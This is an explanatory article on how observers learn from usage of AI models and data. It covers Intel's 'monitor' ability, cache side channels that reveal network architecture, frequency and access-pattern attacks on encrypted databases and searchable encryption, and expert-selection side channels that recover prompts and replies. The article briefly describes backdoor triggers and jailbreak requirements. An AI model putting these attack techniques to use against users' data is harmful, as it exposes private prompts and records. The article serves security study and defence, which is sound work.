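# What an adversary learns from how often an AI model or dataset is used

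## What it means to monitor an AI asset without reading it

Monitoring an AI asset means observing whether and how often anyone uses it, without reading it. The asset can be a model, a dataset or a single prompt. The observer can be a hosting company, another customer on the same machine or somebody watching the network. What they learn depends a good deal on what they already knew.

Suppose a lender runs a private model on a rented cloud service, and a former contractor can still open the account's activity log because the lender forgot to remove her access. The log shows 40 calls to the model every night, but it doesn't contain the prompts (the text that goes into the model), the answers, or the model's weights (the numbers set by training). The contractor can tell that the model exists and is in service, that something calls it after hours, and roughly how heavily it is used. She can't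 tell what the calls are about, or whether they are 40 jobs or one job in 40 steps. If the count jumps to 400 next week, she will know that something changed at the lender but not what. But if she remembers that the nightly run handles new loan applications, one call each, she can work out the number of applications per day without reading any of them. The lender may well want to keep that number private.

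A model is a trained program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A dataset is a collection of examples or documents used to train a model, test it or give it material to consult. Text models read and write in tokens, short chunks of text that are often a word or part of one. An API (application programming interface) lets one program send requests to another and get replies. A tenant is a customer of a shared computing service. Metered billing charges for the amount of use, commonly by the token, and therefore requires a count of that use.

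Logs like the contractor's are ordinary. Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out models through a service called Bedrock, where logging of full requests and responses is a separate feature that is off by default, according to AWS's *model invocation logging*. The general call log, CloudTrail, records who called which model, from which account and region, and at what time, but none of the model's text, according to Barking Iguana's *Exam Room · AI Practitioner*, a set of practice exam questions. The sample record in AWS's *Monitor bedrock-mantle API calls using CloudTrail* has an empty response field but includes an account number, a project identifier and a tag naming the team behind the call.

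### The Intel scheme

*Threat Modeling for AI*, by Sanchez Vicarte, Spoczynski and Elsaid of Intel (2025), gives a precise definition of monitoring. Threat modeling is the practice of working out what an attacker could do to a system before one tries. In the paper's method, the defender starts from the assets. For every security hole, the defender writes down which asset it touches and how much control over or visibility into that asset it would give an attacker, then compares the list with what known attacks require. In most other frameworks for AI, the defender starts from a known attack and checks whether each step would work on a given product.

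Visibility is the confidentiality side of this, and the authors split it into four abilities:

- Inspect: read the asset.
- Partially inspect: read some of it.
- Indirectly inspect: infer its properties from something else. Training data is their standard case. Nobody ships it with a deployed model, but the model memorizes some of it, so an attacker can learn about the data by studying how the model behaves.
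- Monitor: see whether anyone consumes the asset, and how often. This need not include any ability to read the asset or to infer what is in it.

"Consume" covers any use by a person or a system, such as querying a model, downloading a dataset or looking up one entry in a table.

The paper also has a table showing which abilities imply others. For example, anyone who can read a whole dataset can read part of it. Monitoring ranks just above having no ability at all and implies no other ability. That seems right, because knowing that somebody opened a file does not let an adversary read it. But higher-ranked abilities do not always include monitoring. A thief with a stolen copy of a model's weights can read all of them without knowing how often the owner uses the original.

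The ranking has a practical consequence. When defenders compare their list of holes with the requirements of attacks, they count implied abilities too. A hole that gives only monitoring brings nothing else along, so it matters only for attacks whose requirements name monitoring, and none of the attacks that the authors work through in their text does. Their main example is a backdoor attack, which trains a hidden trigger into a classifier so that, say, extremist ads carrying an imperceptible pattern get past a content filter. It needs the ability to add to the training data and to make small changes to the inputs. A jailbreak of a company's document assistant needs crafted queries, a way past the filter and sight of the unfiltered answer. Two attacks on a coding agent go through its project files and its debugger. A defender who used only these examples as a checklist would write "monitor"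 next to a hole and find that it enabled nothing. (The authors also use "monitoring" for the operator's own metrics and drift checks, which is a different thing, although an attacker who managed to read those metrics would be monitoring the model by another road.)

Even a weak ability can be harmful, because in Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues' account, an attacker can convert one ability into another. Their example is model fingerprinting, which means identifying a model from the traces it leaves while it runs.

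*Cache Telepathy* (Yan, Fletcher and Torrellas, 2018), the study behind that example, considers an attacker whose program runs on the same processor chip as somebody else's neural network. The attacker times their own program's memory accesses, without reading the network's weights. Programs on a chip share a small, fast memory called the cache, so the time an access takes depends on what the other program has just used. This timing is a side channel, an unintended by-product of a computation that carries information about it.

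The timing mostly gives the attacker counts. Neural networks do much of their work by multiplying matrices. If every unit in a network feeds every unit of the next layer, the network does one multiplication per layer, so the number of multiplications is the number of layers. Convolutional layers, the kind used for images, do one multiplication for each image in a batch, so the attacker has to divide by the batch size. The batch size shows up as a run of multiplications with identical dimensions. The software library also cuts large matrices into blocks of a known size, so counting blocks gives the dimensions of the matrices, and from those the number of neurons or filters in each layer. For VGG, a well-known image network, running on the OpenBLAS library, these counts cut the possible architectures from more than 10<sup>35</sup> to 16.

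The attack narrowed the model to sixteen candidate shapes but left its weights unknown, so the attacker had not stolen the model. The result also reflects the hardware of its time. Yan and colleagues attacked networks running on general-purpose processors, and justified the choice by pointing to Facebook's heavy reliance on them. To use the counts, the attacker had to understand the library's code and know its block size, both of which were public or easy to work out. Such knowledge, which an adversary already has and combines with a trace of use, is called auxiliary knowledge. With it, the attacker exposed the private model's structure by counting how often the model called a public routine. In Intel's vocabulary, one could describe this as monitoring one asset and indirectly inspecting another.

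Morla (2019) had already raised the general concern in *Ten AI Stepping Stones for Cybersecurity*, warning security teams that the daily use of their AI might reveal more than they wanted. He devoted one sentence to this before discussing reverse engineering.

### What a usage signal can show

A usage signal is any observable trace of an asset being used, such as a log entry, a response time, a burst of network packets or a line on a bill. The complete record would be a list of events (*u*, *a*, *t*), each meaning that user *u* used asset *a* at time *t*. Almost all observers see only a reduced version of this list, and the information they lose depends on how it was reduced.

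The least an observer can learn is that an asset was used. A single recorded event is enough to show that a private model is live or that a company has picked up a particular dataset, and sometimes that is all an attacker wants to know. In one kind of backdoor attack, for example, the attacker plants the trigger in a public dataset. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues observe that the attacker is often assumed to host that dataset and must somehow make sure that the victim uses it. A host who can recognize the victim's download has a good sign that this step has worked.

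To interpret a usage count, an observer has to know whether it measures calls, tokens, downloads or people. Forty calls could come from forty employees, or from one program that retries whenever it gets an error. Counts reveal more when they differ between items, because an observer who knows how common each item should be can start matching counts to items.

Knowing when an asset is used can also suggest who or what is using it. A burst at two in the morning looks like a scheduled job, while traffic that starts at nine and dips at lunch looks like people in an office and hints at their time zone. A full list of times contains strictly more information than a count. Anyone who has the list can add up the entries, and a total above zero shows that the asset was in use, but a monthly total doesn't show when each use happened.

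An observer can also learn from which assets someone used together. Suppose one account downloads a set of chest X-rays and an hour later begins calling an image model. Together these events suggest a project, though each is unremarkable alone. To connect them, the observer needs each event to have some label for the asset and some link to a common user, which a plain count doesn't provide. The record of which entries or parts were used, in what order and how often, is called an access pattern. It can be just as informative within a single asset, where it shows which table rows or model components were used together.

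### Who is in a position to look

Intel publishes a list of nine adversaries that its engineers use when they assess products, in Intel's *Threat Modeling*. Several of them correspond to people who could monitor an AI asset. The list is built around attacks on computing hardware and what runs on it, so it has no entry for a website that hosts datasets, or for a colleague who knows the password. For AI assets, the observers that matter are these:

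- The host of the data. A site that serves datasets or model files can log each download with a time and a network address. The host usually has the content already, so the secret at stake is the user's interest in it.
- Another tenant. This observer has no access to anybody else's log, but shares hardware or stored results with other customers and can time their effects. Intel's "software side channel adversary" is close to this: it gathers statistics on execution, watches the use of hardware resources and can often influence that use by competing for them. The attacker in *Cache Telepathy* was a tenant of this kind.
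- Someone on the network, for instance an employer, an internet provider or the owner of a Wi-Fi point. Encryption hides the text of a request but, as Morla points out, leaves timings, sizes and some headers in the open. Intel's network adversary may go further and control the network as well as watch it.
- A holder of the same account. Colleagues, contractors and people with a stolen key may be able to see logs, dashboards and bills. On Bedrock, AWS delivers the full-content log only to destinations in the same account and region. If the owner has turned that log on, an account holder with permission to open it is no longer monitoring but reading.
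- The cloud operator. It runs the machines and the meters, so it is the one observer likely to have something near the complete list of events. Intel's counterpart is the "system software adversary", with full control over the operating system or the layer that separates tenants from one another.

A person can move between these positions, and their abilities change when they do. An operator that serves a model itself ordinarily handles the prompts in readable form, so it can do much more than monitor usage. An operator that only rents machines to a customer who encrypts everything on them may be able to see only how busy the machines are.

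### Why this is not model extraction

Monitoring is easy to confuse with model extraction, in which an attacker tries to steal a hosted model by sending it queries that reveal its architecture and parameters (US National Institute of Standards and Technology [NIST], 2025). The earliest demonstrations worked against several online services, on models ranging from logistic regression to neural networks. An attacker may solve for the weights algebraically from the replies, or use a learning method to choose the most informative queries.

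Either way, the attacker needs the model's answers. NIST's glossary defines *query access* as the ability to issue queries to a trained model and obtain predictions or generations from it. The contractor with the lender's log can do neither, because someone else sent the forty calls and received the replies.

NIST lists six capabilities that an attacker of predictive AI (models that classify or forecast rather than generate text or images) may have: control over training data, the model, test data, labels, and source code, plus query access. Observing other people's use of the model is not one of them. This omission matters for defense because two of the countermeasures NIST lists against extraction, limiting how many queries a user may send and detecting suspicious queries, don't affect an observer who sends none.

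Monitoring an AI asset can sometimes reveal its contents. NIST counts side channels as a third route to extraction and cites work that recovered simple neural networks from electromagnetic emissions, a physical effect of the computation. An attacker can also combine monitoring with queries. The query-based extraction attack that Yan and colleagues discuss assumed that the attacker already knew the target's architecture, and counting matrix multiplications was a way to narrow down the possible architectures.

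## Frequency analysis before modern AI services

Armies drew conclusions from messages they couldn't read long before AI services existed. They called this traffic analysis, the study of everything about a message except its text, such as who sent it, to whom, when, and how many others went out that day. *The History of Traffic Analysis* (Borrmann, Kvetkas and colleagues, 2013) compares it to studying envelopes without opening them. For example, a pile of letters from banks and collection agencies suggests that the recipient has money trouble.

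### Message counts in wartime

In March 1918 the German army began using a new field cipher, ADFGVX. The French codebreaker Georges Painvin solved it in early April, but the Germans changed the key every day and the French only ever solved ten keys. On the other days the Allies could count the messages they intercepted but not read them. *The Origination and Evolution of Radio Traffic Analysis*, a history in the US journal *Cryptologic Quarterly*, quotes an American army codebreaker, Lieutenant J. R. Childs, as saying that the number of intercepted messages always rose noticeably above normal several days before an operation. Analysts could therefore forecast roughly when some of the later German offensives would begin.

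They could do this because they had logged enough traffic to know what a normal day looked like, and because they knew that German army corps used this cipher mainly for orders connected with an advance. A similar rise in messages about rations would have been much harder to interpret. Childs claimed success for only some of the offensives, and his remark includes no figure for false alarms.

French analysts had been sorting German radio stations by activity since the start of the war. A station that always exchanged messages with the same correspondents was probably a higher headquarters. Among the subordinate stations, those that sent frequent messages probably served cavalry, while the quieter ones belonged to slower-moving corps and infantry divisions. The French also used callsigns and signal strength, and identified four main German combat groups at the outbreak of war. Intercepted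 messages in unencrypted German later confirmed these findings.

Timing could be as useful as volume. During the Vietnam War, North Vietnamese recruits used a civil radio network to send messages home as they left for the south. American analysts had worked out that the journey took about four months, so when message volume surged, they could forecast more troops in the south within that time. Borrmann and colleagues call this method less precise than others.

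A correct observation can do harm if the background knowledge used to interpret it is wrong. On the morning of the Battle of Jutland in 1916, British direction finders correctly placed the callsign DK in the German port of Wilhelmshaven. Rear Admiral Thomas Jackson asked his analysts whose callsign it was, learned that it belonged to the German commander, Admiral Scheer, and had the British fleet told that the German flagship was still in harbor. The analysts knew that Scheer used a different callsign at sea and left DK behind as cover, but Jackson hadn't asked them about this.

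The side under observation can also fake its traffic or stop it. In the First World War, the British kept up radio traffic that made Australian and Canadian units appear to be in Flanders while those units moved to Amiens under radio silence. Retired US Navy captain Duane Whitlock (2023) says traffic analysis has "little if any effectiveness" against a target that stays off the air. A business that depends on a hosted model can't easily stop querying it.

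### What one count can support

As a numerical example of Childs's kind of inference, suppose a company's private model receives an average of 10 calls an hour in ordinary use and 20 an hour during a product launch. An observer sees only the hourly count and wants to know whether a launch is under way. If calls arrive independently at a steady average rate *λ*, the count follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly *k* calls is *λ*<sup>*k*</sup>*e*<sup>−*λ*</sup>/*k*!.

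The observer answers "launch" whenever the count is 15 or more. A count of *k* is 2<sup>*k*</sup>*e*<sup>−10</sup> times as likely during a launch as in an ordinary hour, and 15 is the lowest count for which this ratio exceeds 1. With this rule the observer says "launch" about 90% of the time when there is one and about 8% of the time when there isn't. The observer's advantage is the probability of answering "yes" when the answer is yes, minus the probability of answering "yes" when it is no. Here it is about 0.81, calculated from the unrounded probabilities. The advantage is 0 for someone who ignores the count and guesses, and 1 for someone who is never wrong.

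The advantage of 0.81 does not reflect how rare launches are. If a launch occurs in one hour out of 100, then 10,000 hours include 100 launch hours, of which the observer flags about 90. The observer also wrongly flags about 827 of the 9,900 ordinary hours, so a "launch" answer is right only about 10% of the time. That is still ten times better than the 1% the observer started with, and may be good enough for deciding where to look next, but it would be a poor basis for trading the company's shares.

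A stricter cut-off reduces false alarms but misses more launches. At 20 calls or more, the observer catches only 53% of launch hours, and the advantage falls to about 0.53, but false alarms drop to about 0.3% of ordinary hours and a positive answer is right about 61% of the time. Longer observation helps more. Suppose launches fill three-hour blocks and one block in 100 is still a launch. The average is then 30 calls in an ordinary block and 60 in a launch block. A cut-off of 44 catches about 99% of launches, with false alarms in about 1% of ordinary blocks, and a positive answer is right about half the time. Childs's analysts also had a longer observation period, with several days of raised traffic to look at.

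All these figures depend on knowing the two averages and on the calls being independent. Real programs send calls in batches and retry failed ones, so the counts vary more than they would under a Poisson distribution, which causes more false alarms.

### Matching a histogram to known frequencies

Frequency analysis lets an observer identify hidden items by comparing how often each one occurs with known frequencies. The Arab philosopher al-Kindi described it in the ninth century as a way to break ciphers. If a cipher always replaces each letter with the same symbol, the most common symbol probably stands for the most common letter.

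Some encrypted databases have the same weakness. A company that stores encrypted records in the cloud usually wants the server to find, say, every patient with a given risk level. Deterministic encryption makes this possible by always turning the same value into the same code. The server can then compare codes without decrypting anything, but anyone who copies the encrypted column can count how often each code appears.

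In an example with invented numbers, a hospital table has 10,000 rows and a column that uses four codes for a patient's risk of dying. An attacker counts how often each code appears, looks up how common each risk level is in public hospital statistics, sorts both lists from most to least common, and matches them in order.

| Code in the stolen column | Rows | Public statistics | Attacker's match |
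|---|---:|---|---|
| K7 | 6,100 | 58% minor | minor |
| Q2 | 2,300 | 25% moderate | moderate |
| T9 | 1,200 | 12% major | major |
| X4 | 400 | 5% extreme | extreme |

Three of the four public percentages are slightly off for this hospital, but the method still works because only the order has to agree. Suppose a second hospital takes harder cases and has 1,800 patients at major risk and 1,700 at moderate risk. The same method swaps the two labels and gets 3,500 rows wrong, and the attacker sees no sign of the error. If two counts are tied, the attacker has to guess which label belongs to which. The arithmetic would be the same if the counts were lookups instead of stored rows, as with the embedding tables of a recommendation model.

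Naveed, Kamara and Wright (2015), in *Inference Attacks on Property-Preserving Encrypted Databases*, tried this on real patient data. They targeted the 200 largest hospitals in a 2009 national sample of US inpatients, each with about 13,000 to 122,000 patients. They took the public frequencies from the 2004 edition of the sample, which shared less than 4% of its hospitals with the 2009 edition. The table gives their results for selected columns under deterministic encryption.

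| Column | Possible values | Patients recovered | Share of hospitals |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Died in hospital | 2 | all | 100% |
| Mortality risk | 4 | all | 99% |
| Disease severity | 4 | all | 51% |
| Race | 6 | at least 60% | 69.5% |
| Main diagnosis group | 25 | at least 40% | 27.5% |
| Age | 125 | at least 10% | 84.5% |
| Length of stay | 365 | at least 83% | 50% |

The perfect score in the top row required hardly any outside knowledge, because an attacker only has to know that more hospital patients survive than die. Age is harder to recover because many ages are about equally common. Length of stay has even more possible values, but most patients go home within a few days, so an attacker who correctly identifies the few most common lengths recovers most of the column. When Naveed and colleagues replaced the 2004 sample with public data from Texas alone, accuracy fell slightly for race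 and diagnosis, which they attributed to regional differences in population.

They also tried a second method that uses the sizes of the counts as well as their order. It finds the pairing that minimizes the total squared difference between the two histograms. In their experiments it decrypted exactly the same entries as simple ranking, and they left open whether the two methods are equivalent. Identical results are expected for squared differences, because once the squares are multiplied out, only the sum of products of paired frequencies depends on the pairing. The total difference is smallest when that sum is largest, which happens when both lists are in the same order. The size of the remaining mismatch can also help an attacker identify what a column contains. It distinguished the sex column from the died-in-hospital column at all 200 hospitals, although each has two values, and race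 from three similar columns at 152.

Any further leak makes matching much easier. Some databases use order-preserving encryption, where a larger value always gets a larger code, so that the server can sort the rows. An attacker can then match each code to a value using the share of rows with smaller codes, as well as the code's frequency. Using both, Naveed and colleagues recovered age for at least 99% of patients at 82.5% of the large hospitals.

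### Naming a search term from its results

Naveed's attacker has a copy of the data but never sees anyone use it. Searchable encryption, a more careful design, hides equal values in storage but leaks information each time someone searches. The client sends a scrambled token in place of a keyword, and the server returns the encrypted documents that match. The server can't read the token or the documents, but it can see the access pattern, meaning which documents it returned for each search.

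Islam, Kuzu and Kantarcioglu (2012), in *Access Pattern disclosure on Searchable Encryption*, use a collection of documents about baseball to explain the danger of disclosing access patterns. Three tokens whose results overlap unusually often are probably "New", "York" and "Yankees". "New" and "York" also appear together in mentions of the city or the state, so they are the two tokens with the largest overlap, and the third is "Yankees".

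The attack applies this reasoning to every pair of tokens at once. The attacker starts with a table *M* giving the probability that any two keywords appear in the same document. For every two tokens, the attacker counts the documents returned for both and divides by the total number of documents. The attacker then looks for the assignment of keywords to tokens that minimizes the sum of squared differences between these observed shares and the entries in *M*. Finding the best assignment is NP-complete, which in practice means no known method is fast on large cases, so the attack uses simulated annealing, a search that makes random changes and gradually becomes more selective about which ones it keeps.

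The test data were 30,109 emails from the sent folders of Enron employees, which US regulators had made public. With 1,500 possible keywords and 150 searches, the attack identified nearly 80% of the searches, even when the attacker knew none of them in advance. Random guessing would identify about one in 1,500. The searches were artificial because there was no record of real searches of these emails.

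In 2015, David Cash and three co-authors described a simpler approach, the Count attack, which starts from the number of results a search returns. If an attacker knows that only one keyword occurs in exactly 437 emails, a search that returns 437 emails must be for that keyword. When several keywords share a count, the attacker can tell them apart by how often they appear in the same emails as keywords already identified.

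One objection is that a person who knows such exact counts must already have the emails. Islam and colleagues described their requirement as a "modicum" of prior knowledge, but most of their experiments assumed that *M* was perfect. When they added random noise as variable as the table's own entries, the attack still identified what they called a reasonable number of searches. That is a fairly gentle test, because an attacker who built *M* from another company's email would make systematic errors, not random ones. Naveed and colleagues report that Cash and his co-authors found the 2012 attack too inaccurate to use unless the adversary already knew most of the data.

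Blackstone, Kamara and Moataz (2020), in *Revisiting Leakage Abuse Attacks*, made this objection measurable by defining an attack's known-data rate, the fraction of the client's data that the adversary must already have. They pointed out practical limits of both the 2012 attack and the Count attack, but they also designed four new attacks that rely on much weaker assumptions. One matches keywords by the sizes of the documents returned and recovers a relatively high share of searches even when only a small subset of the documents has leaked.

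Hiding search results doesn't fully protect keywords either. Islam and colleagues proposed adding false matches until every keyword shares its exact result list with at least *α* − 1 others, so that an attacker relying on result lists alone can identify a keyword with probability at most 1/*α*. They warned that an attacker who used the frequency of searches might still succeed. Oya and Kerschbaum (2020) later built an attack of this kind. Most searchable encryption also reveals whether two searches are for the same keyword, so the server can count how often each keyword is used. They combined those counts with what was visible of the results, some background data and knowledge of how often people search for each term, and recovered keywords despite defenses designed to hide access patterns.

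### Rebuilding a database from the number of results

An attacker who knows enough about the queries can also do without knowledge of the data. Kellaris, Kollios and colleagues (2016), in *Generic Attacks on Secure Outsourced Databases*, studied range queries, such as a request for all patients aged 30 to 45. Their attacker knows the number of records and the number of possible values for each, *N*, but has no statistics about the patients and can't read the queries. The one strong assumption is that every possible range is equally likely to be queried.

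Under that assumption, how often a record comes back reveals its value. Of the *N*(*N* + 1)/2 possible ranges, *x*(*N* − *x* + 1) include the value *x*. With ten possible values there are 55 ranges, of which 10 include the value 1 and 30 include the value 5, so over many queries a record with value 5 comes back three times as often as one with value 1. The value 10 is also in 10 ranges, so the attacker can't tell the data from its mirror image. To orient the records consistently, the attacker picks one near an end of the scale and counts how often each of the others comes back with it.

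Kellaris and colleagues then described an attack that uses only the number of records each query returns, not their identities. Oblivious memory, which hides the stored items a program touches, doesn't by itself prevent this because it doesn't hide the size of the answer. The attacker first estimates how many of the possible range queries return exactly one record, exactly two, and so on. These totals depend on the gaps between neighboring records. For instance, a range that returns every record must start at or before the lowest record and end at or after the highest, so the number of such ranges is the number of possible starting points times the number of possible end points. Each of the other totals gives a similar equation. Together the equations describe a polynomial that is the product of two others, one with the gaps as its coefficients and one with the same gaps in reverse order.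 Factoring it reveals the gaps, which the attacker uses to work out the values.

Sometimes more than one answer fits. With eleven possible values, records at 1 and 6 produce the same totals as records at 3 and 10. In each case, six ranges return both records, 35 return one and 25 return neither. This ambiguity didn't arise in the real data that Kellaris and colleagues tested. They ran both attacks on 6,786 databases built from columns such as age, mortality risk and length of stay in US hospital records, and reconstructed every one, except that they couldn't tell a database from its mirror image.

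The attack needs roughly *N*<sup>4</sup> queries, and the researchers proved that no attacker of this kind can do substantially better in general. That is 256 queries for mortality risk, which has four values, and about 17.7 billion for length of stay, which has 365. At a thousand queries a day, a hospital would take a morning to produce the first number and almost 49,000 years to produce the second. The researchers simulated the query collection when it would have taken more than an hour. If every possible value occurs in the data, an attacker who sees which records come back needs only about *N*<sup>2</sup> log *N* queries, because the order of the records is then enough to determine their values.

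Kellaris and colleagues admit that people don't choose ranges uniformly at random, but argue that a good system should protect its data whatever users ask, and that nearly uniform queries over a small part of the scale are realistic. The first argument sets a fair standard for designers, but it doesn't show that a given hospital is at risk. *Pump Up the Volume* (Grubbs, Lacharite and colleagues, 2018) answered the objection more directly with attacks that also use only the number of results but need no assumptions about how the data or queries are distributed. These attacks were aimed at large databases with many values and records, where the earlier method was least practical. Thomas (2022), in a Delft thesis, notes that most attacks on encrypted range queries still assume something about the queries or about how densely the data fill the scale, and that they perform worse when the assumption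 is false.

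## Which parts of a model are used, from embedding tables in 2022 to experts in 2026

Some AI models contain something close to the databases in those attacks. A recommendation model, which picks products, videos or ads for a user, uses embedding tables to turn categories such as brands and age groups into numbers. Each category has its own row, which holds a list of numbers the model learned in training. If a shopper recently looked at brand 12, the model fetches row 12 of its brand table.

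Encrypting the row's contents doesn't hide the brand, because the row's position is enough to identify it. *Efficient Memory Side-Channel Protection for Embedding Generation in Machine Learning* (Umar, Marathe and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a gender table in data from the Chinese shopping site Taobao. The table has two rows, 0 for male and 1 for female, so anyone who can see which row the program fetched knows the shopper's gender. Language models also have an embedding table, with a row for every token, and the list matching tokens to row numbers is usually public. An observer who sees the row numbers in order can therefore read the prompt.

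### What lookups reveal about shoppers

*Data Leakage via Access Patterns of Sparse Features* (Hashemi, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) was an early demonstration of how much these lookups reveal. The attacker is an intruder or a dishonest employee inside the cloud that runs the model. Encryption and other safeguards protect the user's request, the calculations and the network traffic, but the attacker can see which rows the model fetches. The researchers assumed this ability without measuring it, and took the row numbers directly from public datasets. Their main dataset has 723 million records of what 1.14 million Taobao users browsed, saved or bought over 22 days in 2017.

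They first tried to identify users from their profiles. Apart from the user ID, each profile has eight entries, such as age group, gender, city level and whether the user is a student. These could combine in 2.1 million ways, but only 1,120 combinations occur in the data, and 56 of those belong to a single user each. An attacker who sees the eight lookups and already has a list of users' profiles can identify those 56 people. Another 1,048 users share their combination with at most nine others. Together, these two groups make up about one user in a thousand. The average combination has about a thousand users, so for most people the lookups narrow the search but don't identify them.

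Leaving the profile out of the request doesn't necessarily protect it, because shopping habits hint at age and gender. If half of a brand's visits come from one age group, an attacker who guesses that group is right half the time. Hashemi and colleagues found that 24% of brands had visitors from only one age group, and 41% from only one gender. These figures probably overstate how often the attack would work on a typical visit, because they count every brand equally, however few visitors it has, and a brand with a single visitor always falls in one age group.

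Tracking users over time was easier. A request to a recommendation model usually includes the user's latest purchases, so it fetches the same few rows each time until the user buys something else. In 98% of 200,000 samples taken at random moments, nobody else had the same last two purchases. An attacker can therefore link requests that fetch the same pair of rows. Linking matching requests up to 11 days apart caught nearly all requests from the same user, and about 98% of the links were correct. This lets the attacker follow a shopper from visit to visit without learning the shopper's name or knowing what the rows stand for.

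### Working out what a hashed row stands for

To identify a brand or an age group, the attacker has to know what the rows stand for. Large services make this harder by hashing, which uses a formula to assign each category number to one of a smaller number of rows, so several categories share a row. They hash to save memory, since the tables can take up tens of terabytes.

Hashing removes little of the information in a lookup. Entropy measures, in bits, how hard a value is to predict. In the Taobao data, shrinking the brand table to a tenth of its size lowers the entropy of each lookup only from 9.9 bits to 9.3. The entropy would be about 18.5 bits if all 379,353 brands were equally popular, but some are far more popular than others.

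Hashemi and colleagues used frequency analysis to infer categories from rows. Their first attacker knows the formula, row = (category + *m*) mod *P*, where *P* is the number of rows, but not the secret number *m*. Changing *m* shifts all the row counts by the same number of places. The attacker predicts the counts from the known popularity of each category, tries every possible shift, and keeps the one that best matches the observed counts. This reveals *m*, and therefore which categories share each row. The attacker then guesses that every lookup of a row was for its most popular category. If gift cards and garden hoses share a row, and gift cards are fifty times as popular, guessing "gift cards" is right 98% of the time.

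On the Taobao data, the first guess was right for 61% to 64% of lookups, and the right answer was among the top ten guesses for 93% or 94%. On six tables from two sets of advertising data, the first guess was right for between 33% and 93% of lookups. The popularity figures and the test lookups were always random samples from the same dataset, so the attacker's background statistics were about as good as they could be. The attacker in Naveed and colleagues' study had a harder task, because the available figures were five years old and mostly came from other hospitals.

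A secret, random assignment of categories to rows is harder to undo. With about 12,000 product categories assigned at random to 1,200 rows, matching by frequency alone recovered the category for 23% of lookups.

Pairs of lookups gave better results. Let *X* be a table of how often each pair of categories appears as a shopper's last two purchases, and *Y* the same table for pairs of rows. Let *B* be the unknown assignment, with a 1 where a category belongs to a row and a 0 elsewhere. Then *Y* = *BXB*<sup>T</sup>, and the attacker looks for the *B* that makes the two sides as close as possible. This resembles the attack by Islam and colleagues on pairs of search terms. Finding the best *B* is again impractical for large tables, so the researchers built it up one column at a time.

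The method recovered the category for 94% of lookups when the hashed table had 80% as many rows as the original, but for fewer with smaller tables, where more categories share a row. The improvement from 23% to 94% is therefore due to both the larger table and the better method. On the brand table, which has about thirty times as many entries, the attack recovered fewer than half of the lookups at every size.

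The researchers acknowledge that the main limit of their work is that it assumes a far stronger attacker than cloud providers usually plan for. Most of the attacks fail if the cloud reliably prevents others from observing which parts of memory the model reads.

Umar and colleagues showed that this protection can fail even on hardware designed for confidential work. They put an embedding table with 256 rows inside an Intel SGX enclave, a protected area of memory that even the operating system can't read. Another program on the same processor timed its own use of the shared cache to work out which row the program in the enclave had looked up. The demonstration covered only 25 cache locations, and the attacker sped up the preparation by using the table's physical memory address, which a malicious operating system could find out. But it demonstrated the step that Hashemi and colleagues had assumed.

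### Models that choose between experts

Many newer language models also use different parts for different inputs. A mixture-of-experts model has layers that contain many sub-networks, called experts. In each of these layers, a small network called a router scores the experts for every token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. In DeepSeek-V2 Lite, for example, 26 layers have 64 such experts each, and the router picks six per layer for each token. Using only a few experts saves a lot of computation, but which ones are used depends on the text.

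A row of an embedding table corresponds to one word, but an expert handles many different tokens, and the router's choice also depends on the surrounding text. A single selection therefore reveals little, and an attacker has to combine selections from many layers. The attacker also needs training examples, so they run a copy of the model on text they already have and record which experts it uses. They then train a second model on these examples to work out the text from the record. The examples serve as the auxiliary knowledge that hospital statistics and popularity figures provided in the earlier attacks.

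An attacker can learn more from an ordered record of expert selections than from a total for each expert. When a model reads a prompt, it processes all the tokens together, and each expert works through its share at once. The attacker may be able to tell how many tokens an expert handled, but not which ones. When the model writes its reply, it produces one token at a time, so the attacker can record the experts used for each token in order.

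Ding, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MoEcho*, call the totals the *expert load* and the ordered record the *expert sequence*. If *S*<sub>*i*,*t*</sub> is 1 when expert *i* processes token *t* and 0 when it doesn't, the load of expert *i* for a prompt of *N* tokens is

*L*<sub>*i*</sub> = *S*<sub>*i*,1</sub> + *S*<sub>*i*,2</sub> + … + *S*<sub>*i*,*N*</sub>.

The sum discards the order, but each expert in each layer has its own sum, so DeepSeek-V2 Lite produces a detailed histogram of 1,664 sums per prompt. Ding and colleagues found that 353 of these sums differed significantly between prompts about the common cold and prompts about hemophilia. Only 85 differed significantly between prompts about liver cancer and prompts about colon cancer, which are closer in meaning.

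### What researchers have measured on real machines

Ding and colleagues built side channels for both kinds of record. In all of them, the attacker's program runs on the same machine as the model. On an ordinary processor, how long each expert keeps the caches busy reflects its load, and how quickly an expert's memory can be accessed shows whether the model has just used it. On a graphics processor (GPU), a performance-monitoring tool shows how many threads each expert is running, and memory timing again reveals which experts have been active.

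The table shows how well the attacks on DeepSeek-V2 Lite worked with these measurements and with selections the researchers read directly from the software.

| Attacker's record | What the attacker recovers | Selections read directly | Measured on a processor | Measured on a GPU |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Total per expert | Illness named in a prompt | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| Ordered selections | Tokens of the model's reply | 93.6% | 92.8% | 82.5% |

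The two rows describe quite different tasks. With totals, the attacker chose from a prepared list of 116 illnesses, so a random guess would be right 0.86% of the time. The prompts were short, artificial health records that all followed known templates. With ordered selections, the attacker rebuilt the reply token by token, and many errors were near misses such as "home" for "house".

In further tests, the researchers only read the selections directly. These tests showed that the first result depended on the templates. When the illness appeared in free-form text, accuracy on DeepSeek-V2 Lite fell to 56.5% for short prompts and 68.8% for long ones. Accuracy also depended on the model's design. On TinyMixtral, which has only four large experts per layer, it was 9.5% for short free-form prompts. Replies were also harder to reconstruct when the attacker had trained on a different kind of text.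 An attacker trained on medical questions recovered 67.8% of the tokens in replies to general prompts, compared with 93.6% after training on similar prompts.

Totals can also reveal information about pictures. Ding and colleagues showed photographs of 300 celebrities to DeepSeek-VL2, a model that accepts images, and tried to identify each person from the expert loads. Their first guess was right 25% of the time, compared with 0.3% by chance. They also inferred 40 yes-or-no facial features with an average accuracy of 85%, but always answering "no" already scores well on a rare feature such as baldness.

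For the measured attacks to work on an ordinary processor, the attacker's program has to share a core with the model. On a GPU, it needs access to the performance counters or a shared copy of the model's software library. Noise from other users makes the attacks less accurate. With three more programs running the same model, the share of experts that the attacker identified correctly fell from 99.2% to 81.4% on the processor and from 94.3% to 68.3% on the GPU. All the experiments used a model on a single machine, so they don't show how well the attacks would work on a large service that spreads its experts over many machines.

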